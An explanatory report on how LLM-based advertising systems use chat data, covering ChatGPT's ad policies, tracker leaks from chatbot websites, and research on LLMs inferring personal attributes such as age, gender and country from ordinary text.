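# Privacy risks of LLM-based personalised advertising: what on-device training and encryption do and do not protect against

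## How does a language model choose an ad, and where can personal data leak?

Personalised advertising uses stored information about a person, such as past chats, clicks or purchases, to choose the ads they see. Contextual advertising uses only what the person is reading or asking at that moment, such as when a ski-pass ad appears beside an article about the Alps. Websites have long sold both kinds, but companies now run parts of the process on large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Because LLMs can process ordinary sentences, companies can now use whatever people type into a chatbot to choose ads. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes chat histories as a store of preferences, habits and even secrets.

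Suppose a tenant tells a free chatbot that their rent is three weeks late and asks whether the landlord can evict them. The chatbot explains the notice rules, and an ad for a personal loan appears below the answer. A month earlier, the tenant had asked the same chatbot how to manage after a cut in working hours, and the company kept that chat.

This chatbot is imaginary. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), ChatGPT does not show ads in conversations that disclose housing instability or serious financial hardship, though a passing reference may not count. The same policies let approved US lenders advertise personal loans. An ad like the tenant's would therefore have to get past a filter or appear on a service with looser rules.

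### The path of one ad

Ad systems narrow down the ads in stages, because running the best model over every ad for every request would cost too much and take too long. *GRACE* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the conventional order. Advertisers set rules on attributes such as country, age, gender and location, and the system first discards every ad whose rules exclude the person. Retrieval then uses fast, rough comparisons to pick a smaller set, sometimes from tens of millions of ads. Slower models rank the ads in that set.

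*OmniPreRank* (Kou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba that takes up to 16,000 candidate ads for each request, scores them all with the first layer of a model, runs the remaining layers on 2,000 of them and passes 400 to the final ranking stage. The system's inputs include the user's recent behaviour and, for each candidate ad, items that a search unit pulls from the user's lifelong record.

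A chatbot adds two steps at the start of this process, because a conversation is rarely a neat search query and often doesn't call for an ad. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Microsoft deployed in its Copilot assistant. A gate that combines fixed rules with an LLM determines whether an ad is appropriate from the current message, the earlier conversation, the assistant's reply and, where policy allows, other context about the user. Its training penalised an unwanted ad twice as heavily as a missed opportunity. If an ad is appropriate, a second LLM condenses the conversation into one to three short search phrases, sends them to the retrieval and ranking tools, and selects three ads.

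In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for a hot beach holiday at Christmas with a direct flight from Heathrow, looks at the suggestions, and adds, "Anything not in the Caribbean." That sentence alone is useless for finding ads, so the model reconstructs the full request from the previous turns and searches for beach holidays in the Indian Ocean, the Middle East and Africa.

The tenant's message would go through the same steps. The gate allows an ad, and the LLM writes phrases such as "short-term personal loan" and "budgeting app". By now, a private circumstance has left the chat and entered the ad system as a search query. Eligibility rules remove lenders that do not serve the tenant's area, retrieval returns a few hundred ads, and ranking and an auction leave one. Showing the ad counts as an impression, a tap on it as a click, and a loan application after the tap as a conversion.

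The platform then counts impressions and clicks, while the advertiser reports conversions, either from its own servers or through a pixel, a snippet of code on its website that signals when a visitor buys something or signs up. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists impressions, clicks, spending and conversions among the figures advertisers receive. MediaPost's *OpenAI Opens Ad Platform To CPC Bidding, Self-Serve Buys* reports that these figures are aggregates and that advertisers cannot see individual conversations. But a click takes the person to the advertiser's own site, and OpenAI lets advertisers attach tracking parameters to the link, so the lender can tell which campaign a visitor came from.

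### What the language model does along the way

An LLM can represent a text, an ad or a user as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a computer can compare a chat with millions of ads by arithmetic. A common design, the two-tower model, uses one network for people and another for ads. Both networks place their embeddings in the same space, and the system retrieves the ads nearest to the person's embedding.

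An LLM can also read the candidate ads as text and rank them. Zhang, Fei and Xiao (2026) tested both sorts of ranker in *CHO-Bench* on "context hints", notes hidden from users in which a ChatGPT advertiser describes what it offers, who may want it and when. Adding hints moved an ad up by 0.56 to 1.16 places on average, in pools of about ten ads. The rankers were offline stand-ins for ChatGPT's own, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT may differ. A lender's hint might describe people who are short of cash before payday. If that hint wins the placement, the ad's appearance is evidence that the user is short of cash too.

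An LLM can also summarise a person. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that compiles a text record of each user's age, gender and Pinterest searches, along with searches, web addresses, brands and conversions from other sites. An LLM with extra training on Pinterest's data reads the record and returns 20 advertisers that the user is likely to buy from, plus up to five interests. In offline tests, the model's first guess was the next advertiser the user converted with in just under half of cases, against 35% without the extra training. The record makes this easier by naming advertisers the user has already bought from, and in daily use the system covers only active US users with a conversion in the past 90 days. Still, the output is new personal data that the user never wrote, a ranked guess at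 where they will spend money next.

*What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) repeatedly simulates shoppers with an LLM to estimate how a segment of the public would respond to an ad for a product with no sales history.

Finally, a model can write the ad or blend it into its answer. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue against blending because text generated on the spot may contain invented claims and readers can struggle to recognise it as advertising. In their design the model writes its answer without ads, and the platform then inserts clearly marked ads that advertisers submitted in advance.

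### Predicting the click and running the auction

Ranking needs an estimate of the click-through rate (CTR), the share of impressions that people click, for this person and this ad. Feng, Dai and Gao (2025), in *Personalized Risks and Regulatory Strategies of Large Language Models in Digital Advertising*, give the basic form:

ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

Here ŷ is the predicted chance of a click, h is the embedding of the ad, w is a list of weights learned from past clicks, and b is a constant that sets the base rate. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula contains nothing about the person, so everyone gets the same prediction for the same ad. A system can personalise it by replacing w with a list u that it computes from the user's chat and history, as a two-tower model does.

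As an invented example, suppose embeddings have two entries, the loan ad is (1, 0), a rival ad for a budgeting app is (0, 1), and b is −5. The system computes u = (0.8, 1.0) for the tenant from the current chat alone. The loan ad's predicted click rate is then σ(0.8 − 5), or about 1.5%, and the app's is σ(1.0 − 5), or about 1.8%. Adding the stored chat about reduced hours moves u to (1.5, 1.0), which raises the loan ad's predicted rate to about 2.9%. The lender bids $4 a click and the app's maker bids $5. The platform ranks the two ads by bid times predicted rate, which is its expected revenue from one impression.

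| | Loan ad | Budgeting app |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $4 | $5 |
| Predicted CTR, current chat only | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Expected revenue per impression | 5.9 cents | 9.0 cents |
| Predicted CTR with stored history | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Expected revenue per impression | 11.7 cents | 9.0 cents |

If the stored chat is used, the loan ad wins despite its lower bid; otherwise the tenant sees the budgeting app. Google's *Auction model* gives a more extreme example of the same calculation, in which a $5 bid with an expected value of $2.50 beats a $10 bid with a 10% chance of paying out. In a second-price auction, the type Zhang and colleagues describe for ChatGPT, the lender would pay only what it needed to beat the app, here about $3.07 a click.

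Some systems use further predictions about the person to set the bid. At Alibaba, Kou and colleagues multiply the chance that a click leads to a purchase by the amount the buyer would probably spend, and a bidding rule converts the result into a price.

The design of the auction also affects what advertisers learn. In several proposals, advertisers bid on each query, or on each word as the model generates it. Xu and colleagues object that this typically exposes users' prompts to the bidders. They propose selling "genres" instead, which are broad categories such as hotels or airlines. The lender would bid on a genre such as personal finance ahead of time, and the platform would estimate how well that genre fits a given spot in the answer. The tenant's sentence about the rent would stay with the platform.

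### Five points of exposure

Personal information can escape at five places along this path, and the tenant's case supplies an example of each.

| Point of exposure | What is there in the tenant's case | Who might observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | The rent question, the stored chat about working hours, the search phrases and inferred interests | The platform; someone watching the network; software that can see the screen |
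| Training updates | A gradient, the numbers saying how a model should change to fit the tenant's click on a loan ad | Whoever runs the training, usually the platform |
| Trained model | Traces of the tenant's record in the finished model | Anyone who can query the model |
| Ad shown | A loan ad below an answer about eviction | Software that can see the screen; someone watching the network |
| Reported response | The click, the visit to the lender's site, the loan application | The advertiser; the platform |

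The platform is the company that runs the chatbot and its ad system. It includes people as well as servers, such as the human annotators who labelled 30,000 conversations to train Copilot's gate. The advertiser, here the lender, receives reports and visitors. Someone watching the network could be an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi. Software that can read the screen includes browser extensions and phone apps with permission to read what other apps display.

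Someone can learn about a model's training data by sending the model inputs and studying its outputs, without access to the platform's databases. Du and colleagues review two ways of doing this: membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and extraction, which recovers parts of that data.

Whether a user sees an ad at all may also reveal something about them, whatever the ad is for. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports an audit in which researchers created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to represent different income and racial or ethnic groups. The lower-income accounts were more likely to receive ads, regardless of race. Because the accounts were simulated, the result describes how the system responded to signals the researchers planted, but it suggests that how often ads appear can vary with income.

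### Leakage and profiling

Leakage occurs when someone obtains data they should not have, for example when a browser extension copies the tenant's chat or a lender receives the text of the question about eviction. Profiling occurs when someone who is entitled to the data infers more from it than the person disclosed. The platform received both of the tenant's chats through normal use of the service. If it concludes from them that the tenant is close to insolvency and would accept expensive credit, it has profiled the tenant without any leak.

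A click on an ad can reveal part of the platform's profile of a user to the advertiser. Suppose the lender's campaign reaches only people the platform has profiled as short of money. When the tenant clicks, the lender learns that this visitor is probably short of money, without seeing any of the chat.

Companies and researchers mostly offer four techniques against these exposures. With on-device selection, the user's phone or browser ranks or chooses the ads. With local training, the device adjusts a model using that user's data, which Feng and colleagues propose so that the data need not go to a server.

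Federated learning trains one shared model across many devices. Each device computes an update from its own data, and a server combines the updates, commonly by averaging them. In *Federated Cross-Domain Click-Through Rate Prediction With Large Language Model Augmentation* (2025), the devices also add noise to their gradients before sending them, under a privacy budget like those used in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what a system releases.

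Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of the key can read it. It can protect data on its way to a server, in storage and, with special methods, during computation.

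## What personal data do AI products with advertising use today?

ChatGPT's ad system runs on OpenAI's servers and uses text that OpenAI can read. OpenAI gives users settings they can switch on or off, restricts where ads may appear, and limits what advertisers can see.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, to users of the free plan and of Go, a low-cost subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) reports that ads had reached eight more markets by mid-August and were due in 31 European countries the following week. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

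### What ChatGPT uses to choose an ad

Users can switch ad personalisation on or off. A second switch controls whether the ad system may use past chats and memories, the notes that ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations. OpenAI describes the difference on its help page:

| Information | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Current chat | Used | Used, including replies that ChatGPT has personalised |
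| General location, language | Used | Used |
| Past chats and memories | Not used | Used, unless the second switch is off |
| Ads the user viewed, hid or clicked, and topics of interest | Not used | Used |

Personalised replies can bring old facts into the current chat. For example, ChatGPT's answer to the question about rent may include the tenant's cut in working hours, saved in its memory. OpenAI lists such replies as an ad signal only when personalisation is on.

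OpenAI also receives data from outside the chat. According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), advertisers may tell the company about a person's purchases, which it uses to measure and improve its ads. The European version also lists showing "more relevant ads" among the uses.

ChatGPT does not show ads near chats about sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, or in Temporary Chats, which it leaves out of the user's history. To apply the sensitive-topic rule, OpenAI's software has to read the chat and classify it. The rule governs where ads appear, and does not by itself settle whether a conversation about an illness could influence an ad in a later chat about holidays. OpenAI does state in the US policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. An outsider could test the placement rule by opening many chats on sensitive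 topics and looking for ads, but would need access to OpenAI's servers to check the promise about inference.

Keeping ads away from children also requires some profiling. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, the age of their account, when they use it and the general topics they discuss.

If a user clears their ad history and topics, OpenAI stops using them for ads and removes them from its servers within 30 days. OpenAI gives no fixed retention period for ads data that users don't clear. Clearing this data does not delete the user's chats, so the ad system can still draw on those chats if both switches are on.

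OpenAI publishes five principles for its ads. Ads should help pay for wider access and should not influence ChatGPT's answers. Conversations should stay private from advertisers, users should have control over ads, and ads should not push the company to maximise time spent in the app. The privacy principle covers only advertisers, who receive totals such as views and clicks, plus any messages a user chooses to send them through an ad. OpenAI keeps the conversation. According to the news site 404 Media, contractors working for OpenAI also read some users' chats.

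### Customer lists and the 404 Media test

In October 2026, 404 Media bought two ads in ChatGPT to see how the targeting works. Both warned readers that ChatGPT isn't private and linked to the site's story about the contractors. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes two ways of reaching people. The first is the context hint, which steers the matching but doesn't work as an exact keyword. 404 Media's hints asked for people interested in privacy, including the privacy of ChatGPT itself, or in current technology.

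The other is a custom audience, a list of people that the advertiser uploads. OpenAI compares its accounts with the entries, which can be email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers (codes that Android assigns to each phone). Advertisers may upload emails and phone numbers in plain form or as hashes, which are scrambled strings that can still be matched. Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes plain emails and phone numbers on arrival, as he reports Meta does, and got no direct answer.

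OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that an advertiser can use a list of people to show a campaign only to them, exclude them from it, or multiply its bid for them by 0.1 to 10.

The multiplier can have the same effect as a stored chat. In the invented auction described earlier, the loan ad lost when the platform used only the tenant's current chat, because its expected revenue was 5.9 cents against the budgeting app's 9.0. Suppose the tenant once applied to this lender, and the lender uploads a list of its past applicants with a multiplier of two. The loan ad's expected revenue doubles to 11.8 cents, and it wins without OpenAI using any old chats. The ad is still personalised, but the stored information came from the lender. OpenAI says the personalisation switch turns off the use of other chats, ad history and topics, but doesn't mention advertisers' lists.

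An advertiser needs a list with at least 25,000 matched users to target it or adjust bids for it. Cox describes this as a minimum length for the uploaded file, but entries that match no account don't count, so an advertiser cannot reach the minimum with made-up addresses. Shorter lists work only for exclusion. OpenAI's spokesperson told Cox that being on a list "does not, by itself, cause an ad to be shown" and pointed to the minimum. OpenAI had promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" at launch, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The marketing news site PPC Land gives its own, fuller explanation, which is that a short inclusion list would focus an ad on a few identifiable people, while a short exclusion list only removes people from the audience.

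OpenAI requires an advertiser's audience list to have at least 25,000 people after exclusions, so an advertiser cannot include 25,000 people and then exclude all but one. But the minimum applies to the list, and the number of people who see the ad can be much smaller once the advertiser adds a location and context hints.

Advertisers may also be able to use the published rules to test whether a particular person uses ChatGPT. Ads Manager, the tool advertisers use, labels a list "Exclusion only" when it falls below 25,000 matches. If OpenAI applies this threshold exactly, an advertiser could trim a list one entry at a time until the label appears, then add one email address. If the label goes away, the address belongs to a ChatGPT user. OpenAI could prevent this by making the threshold inexact.

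OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours, but the audience built from it remains available for campaigns, so OpenAI must still keep some record of which accounts matched.

### The cookie on advertisers' websites

OpenAI also receives data from advertisers' websites that carry its conversion pixel. In September 2026 a security researcher publishing as Buchodi's Threat Intel traced the requests a browser makes when it visits ChatGPT and then a site with the pixel. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) describes the sequence.

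On ChatGPT's site, the browser creates a random identifier and sends it to OpenAI. OpenAI returns a signed token, valid for 60 seconds, that contains the identifier and a code for the user's account. The browser passes the token to OpenAI's advertising server, which stores the identifier in the browser as a cookie named `__obi`. The cookie lasts a year, and its settings let the browser send it with requests made from other companies' sites.

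When the person later opens an advertiser's page that carries the pixel, the browser requests the pixel's code from OpenAI and sends the cookie with the request. The code includes a setting meant to exclude such identifiers, but the code runs only after the browser has sent the cookie. The researcher found the cookie in three of the four kinds of request they examined.

The pixel can also send details of the page, such as products the visitor searched for, along with email addresses and phone numbers. The researcher counted 685 events with personal data that the code collected automatically from forms, page text and other tracking tools, compared with 255 with data that the site deliberately supplied. An earlier version also collected names and locations, until OpenAI restricted it on 27 August.

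The researcher could not observe whether OpenAI's servers connect the cookie to the account. But the token contains identifiers for both, which is strong evidence that OpenAI built the system to connect them. OpenAI could add the tenant's visit to the lender's website to its record of them, even if they never clicked an ad.

### What Europeans have to agree to

OpenAI's help page states that personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI will ask people before it personalises their ads. The policy itself shows that the two accounts are consistent.

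OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, gives consent as the legal basis for personalised ads and limits them to places where the feature is available. Anyone who refuses can get "generic" ads or choose a free version with no ads and lower limits. For generic ads, OpenAI relies on legitimate interests, a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without asking first, although people may object. The policy allows for personalised ads, but OpenAI has not yet turned them on in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so it still tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences there. The same policy covers the UK, but OpenAI does not list it among the places without personalised ads.

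Generic ads use the current chat, the person's location, the time of day and the type of device. If a tenant in Germany asks about eviction, OpenAI would therefore use that question for advertising without the tenant's consent, unless its topic filter prevents this. OpenAI also relies on legitimate interests to record which ads people see and click so that it can report totals to advertisers, and refusing personalisation does not stop this recording.

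An earlier Digiday report, *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules*, described a rule from 2 June that was stricter than the August policy and allowed ads only for people who had opted in to them.

### Promises and technical limits

Software enforces some of these protections by limiting what advertisers can do, while others depend on OpenAI keeping its promises about what happens on servers that outsiders cannot inspect.

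| Protection in ChatGPT | Who it restrains | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 25,000 matches for targeting a list | Advertisers | Upload a shorter list |
| Reports that contain totals and no chats | Advertisers | Buy an ad, as 404 Media did, and read the report |
| No ads near sensitive topics | Advertisers and OpenAI's ad system | Open chats on those topics and look for ads |
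| Personalisation switch | OpenAI's ad system | Compare the ads that matched accounts receive, which gives only indirect evidence |
| Deletion of cleared ads data within 30 days | OpenAI | No check from outside |

The limits that outsiders can test most directly are those on advertisers. None of the five stops OpenAI from reading the chat.

### Meta, Google and Microsoft

Meta already had a large advertising business when it launched its assistant, Meta AI. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that Meta planned to start using data from people's AI chats that December to target the ads it sells. A conversation with Meta AI can therefore affect the ads a person sees elsewhere in Meta's apps, whereas OpenAI has so far described ads only inside ChatGPT.

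Microsoft also shows ads in Copilot. Its gate, described earlier, can consider previous messages and other context about the user. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini assistant put words from the user's prompt into its web page's title, which then went to the company's own analytics service, Google Analytics. This is evidence that Google collects those words, but not that it uses Gemini chats to target ads. The same study found no tracking on Duck.ai, the chatbot from the search company DuckDuckGo, which removes users' internet addresses before passing their questions to AI providers.

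### What leaves the page

Chatbot companies also put other firms' code on their pages to measure use, run support windows and advertise themselves. OpenAI, for instance, tells users it gives social networks and ad platforms cookie identifiers, IP addresses and hashed emails or phone numbers to promote its own products. Three research teams recorded what such code collects.

Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots from new accounts in Chrome. They searched the outgoing traffic for the prompt, the chat's title and address, and the account holder's name and email, including encoded and hashed forms. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 25 general chatbots and 17 for education, health or legal advice. They used a modified browser that logs what each script does, so they could tell which user action triggered each leak. Rijo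 (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, tested nine large assistants on the web and eight of their Android apps with health questions, while ignoring, rejecting or accepting cookies.

| Study | Conditions | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 chatbots, one prompt each | 17 shared some information with a third party; 3 sent readable conversation text |
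| Bekos and colleagues | 42 chatbots, US, May 2026, all cookies accepted | 21 sent chat titles to trackers; 9 sent exact prompts |
| IMDEA Networks, as reported by Rijo | 9 assistants, Spain, May 2026 | All 9 contacted an ad or tracking company; 6 websites and 3 apps passed on chat links, titles, prompts or screenshots |

The totals differ partly because the teams defined "third party" differently. Jazlan and colleagues found none on Gemini or Meta AI because they excluded Google's and Meta's own services on those products, while the IMDEA researchers included them. Counts under the narrower definition are a poor guide to profiling, because Meta sells the ads and receives Meta AI chats without needing a tracker.

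Many of the leaks came from ordinary tracking code working as usual. On a shop's website, this code collects page titles, which can show that someone looked at running shoes. A chatbot writes a title for each conversation, so the same code collects something like "Behind on rent, eviction notice". On all nine of the leaking chatbots that Bekos and colleagues examined in detail, trackers received the title when the user opened an earlier chat, because the code counts that as a new page view. You.com included the whole prompt in the page's address, so every tracker that collected the address also received the prompt.

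Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the prompt and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what appears on a page so that the site's owner can replay a visit. Their privacy policies all named some recipients of user data but left out Clarity.

The company that receives the text often also knows who wrote it. Bekos and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts also sent the user's email address to a tracker, in plain or hashed form. Eight of them sent both the text and the email address to the same company, and in six of those cases a shared identifier or a single request linked the two. Seven of the eight specialist services that leaked titles or prompts also sent both to one company. Some health chatbots passed on the researchers' test message about feeling anxious and sleeping badly, word for word.

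ChatGPT was among the 21, three months after it began showing ads. Meta received chat titles, and Google received the user's email address. OpenAI's promise concerns advertisers, and it is not clear whether the wording covers trackers on OpenAI's own pages. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had removed these trackers before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper.

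The team notified the other leaking platforms. TheLawGPT, a legal assistant, corrected its settings. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the report to their staff, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged it.

If anyone with the link to a chat can open it, leaking that link can expose the conversation as well as its title. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), which announced an earlier study of four assistants, warned that Grok and Perplexity were sending such links to trackers, including Meta's. The blogger ndurner objected in *LeakyLM* that the researchers had framed the danger more dramatically than their evidence allowed, because they had not caught any tracker reading a conversation. That objection is fair, but the study does show that a tracker could have opened the Grok and Perplexity chats. It does not show this for ChatGPT or Claude.

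In the nine-assistant study, 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after the researchers rejected non-essential cookies, though an active service does not necessarily receive chat text. Spain's data protection authority has asked for a review at EU level.

Private chats leaked much less data. Seven of the chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues studied offer them, and in those sessions no prompt, title, name or email reached a third party, although five of the seven still contacted outside firms. Bekos and colleagues add that blocking the tracking scripts would have prevented the leaks they saw. Neither measure stops a company from forwarding data from its own servers. ChatGPT, for example, sends data formatted for two analytics firms, Datadog and Statsig, to its own web address, and tests in the user's browser cannot show where the data goes next.

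## What can a language model infer about a person from ordinary text?

Trackers, pixels and customer lists pass on data that already exists, such as a chat title or an email address. A language model can also use other data to infer private facts that nobody wrote down, such as a person's age, income or politics. Researchers call this attribute inference.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short post that doesn't mention the writer's name, city or age. The writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout" and a crowded mall before Maghrib, pays 28 for karak and snacks, and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. Industrial Area is a district of Doha, Maghrib is the Muslim sunset prayer, and karak is a spiced tea popular in the Gulf. The school memory suggests the writer is about 28 to 33.

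LLMs can connect such details because they learned from text in which the details occur together. The topics people raise, the language and slang they use and the prices they mention all carry information, and most of it remains after software deletes names.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to measure how well LLMs infer personal attributes from ordinary text. The researchers gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers had produced the correct answers by reading the same profiles, and the users had not confirmed them, so the score measures agreement with careful readers.

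The team then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across attributes, the tool cut accuracy by 41 percentage points for the easiest inferences, where people had more or less stated the answer, and by 8 points for the hardest.

### How weak clues add up

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied how clues accumulate over a long posting history. Their system uses GPT-4o to pick out people, places, habits and worries from each post and link them in a graph. It then infers one attribute at a time and cites the posts behind each inference. For one synthetic user, it inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and studying, although none mentioned income. The tenant's questions about late rent and reduced hours would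 support a similar guess.

The team also tested real Reddit histories from 208 people, after discarding comments in which users directly stated their age or sex. The system got age right for 81% and sex for 88%, typically citing about 3% of a person's posts as evidence. Deleting those posts is only a partial defence. When the researchers did so for 30 users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, it still guessed 73% correctly, compared with 88% after they deleted the same number of posts at random. The cited posts mattered, but other posts often contained enough evidence to replace them.

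### What 1,057 ChatGPT histories gave away

People write differently to a chatbot than on a public forum. The best evidence on chatbot histories is Zaman and Garimella (2026), *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They paid crowd workers to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, along with their age, gender and country. The final group had 1,057 people: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

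Before removing anything, the researchers classed 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information, most often about work and education, habits, or mood. The median user first disclosed personal information 14% of the way through their history. Outright statements of age made up only 1.5% of these disclosures, and statements of gender 0.3%.

The researchers then used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, to find and discard messages in which users described themselves. They instructed it to flag phrases such as "I am 25", "As a mother" and "As an Indian", and gave "How do I pay my loan?" as an example of a safe message. The same model then predicted each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, without any training on these users.

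The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers of one kind that are right) with recall (the share of people in a group whom it identifies):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For men, precision was 0.79 and recall 0.89, for an F1 of 0.84. The overall figures are averages across the groups, weighted by group size. For comparison, the researchers also scored a rule that always gives the most common answer and a conventional classifier trained on the donors' vocabulary, writing style and topics.

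| Attribute | Commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3, first 5% of history | Llama 3.3, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The result for country is the strongest, but place names may have contributed to it. The researchers used software to detect names of people and places, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they removed those names before the model made its guesses. Language also helped, since a history in Portuguese suggests Brazil. The result for age is weak, barely better than the conventional classifier's.

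Most of the signal for country and gender appears early in a person's chat history. Among people whose country the model identified, the median share of the history it needed to settle on the right answer was 5%, the smallest portion tested. The median for gender was also 5%, though it was 20% for women. The lower figure for men is partly an artefact, because a model that tends to guess "male" is right about men from the start. The median for age was 70%. Regularly deleting old chats would therefore do little to hide a user's country, and somewhat more to hide their age.

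Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, and a newer model might infer more or refuse the task. The donors were also younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries.

### Chats compared with searches and videos

Advertisers have profiled people from their searches and viewing for two decades, so a chatbot history might add nothing. To check, Zaman and Garimella collected Google and YouTube histories from 212 of the Indian donors and repeated the test on each source. They also asked the model to infer each donor's religion, education, income and vote in the 2024 general election.

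| Attribute (F1) | Google Search | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Age bracket | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Vote | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best guesses for age, education and vote. Searches did better on religion and income, perhaps because people type exactly what they want, such as instructions for a prayer. The differences for gender mean little, since 174 of the 212 donors were men. The table lists scores for each source separately, so it doesn't show what a company could infer by combining them.

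In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a version of Google's Gemini guessed people's gender with 76% accuracy from the ads they had seen.

### Who the model got wrong

The errors in the four-country test fell mostly on particular groups. Llama 3.3 misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It missed a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis. Of its roughly 200 wrong answers about country, 113 named the United States or the United Kingdom.

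Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations that the model wrote alongside its guesses. They found four recurring assumptions: people who ask technical questions are men, people with technical skills are Western, people who write fluent English are American, and people with contemporary interests are young. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but the errors follow the same pattern. For example, the model tended to guess that women who asked about Linux or finance were men.

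Such mistakes can also harm people, because a company can still act on a wrong profile. Zaman and Garimella warn that inferences like these could determine who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. If a system infers that a woman is a man, or that a 50-year-old is 30, that person may miss an offer and never learn why, and they can't correct a guess they don't know about.

A system can also attribute someone else's troubles to the user. When the researchers sorted disclosures into types, they told the model to assume that a question is about the person asking unless the user clearly says otherwise, so the 34.5% figure may be somewhat high. An ad system that made the same assumption would treat a woman asking about eviction on behalf of her brother as behind on her own rent, and might show her ads for expensive loans.

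### Can people rewrite their way out?

People could edit these clues out of their text before sending it, and *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can. In the study, 240 Americans read short synthetic comments, each of which let an LLM infer one attribute. They spotted that attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite the comment so that the LLM could no longer infer the attribute.

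| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT, with a simple prompt | 50% |
| Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal details with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using vaguer terms instead | 12% |

The Rescriber figures cover only the 78% of comments in which the tool found something to change, and it is designed to remove explicit details. In one case, it replaced "my wife" with "a family member", but the LLM still inferred that the writer was married.

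Participants mostly paraphrased, which left the revealing details in the text. Making a detail more general, leaving it out or adding ambiguity worked much better. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the LLM still inferred that the writer was in Munich. A participant prevented this inference by changing the palace to a local ghost story spot and the monarch to a man.

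Software can do better by testing its own rewrites. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model tries to infer the attribute and explains its reasoning, and an LLM then edits the words that the reasoning relied on. These steps repeat several times. On one set of synthetic comments, the method cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27–28% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 24–34%. On a second set, both models still inferred the attribute correctly 34–42% of the time after the edits.

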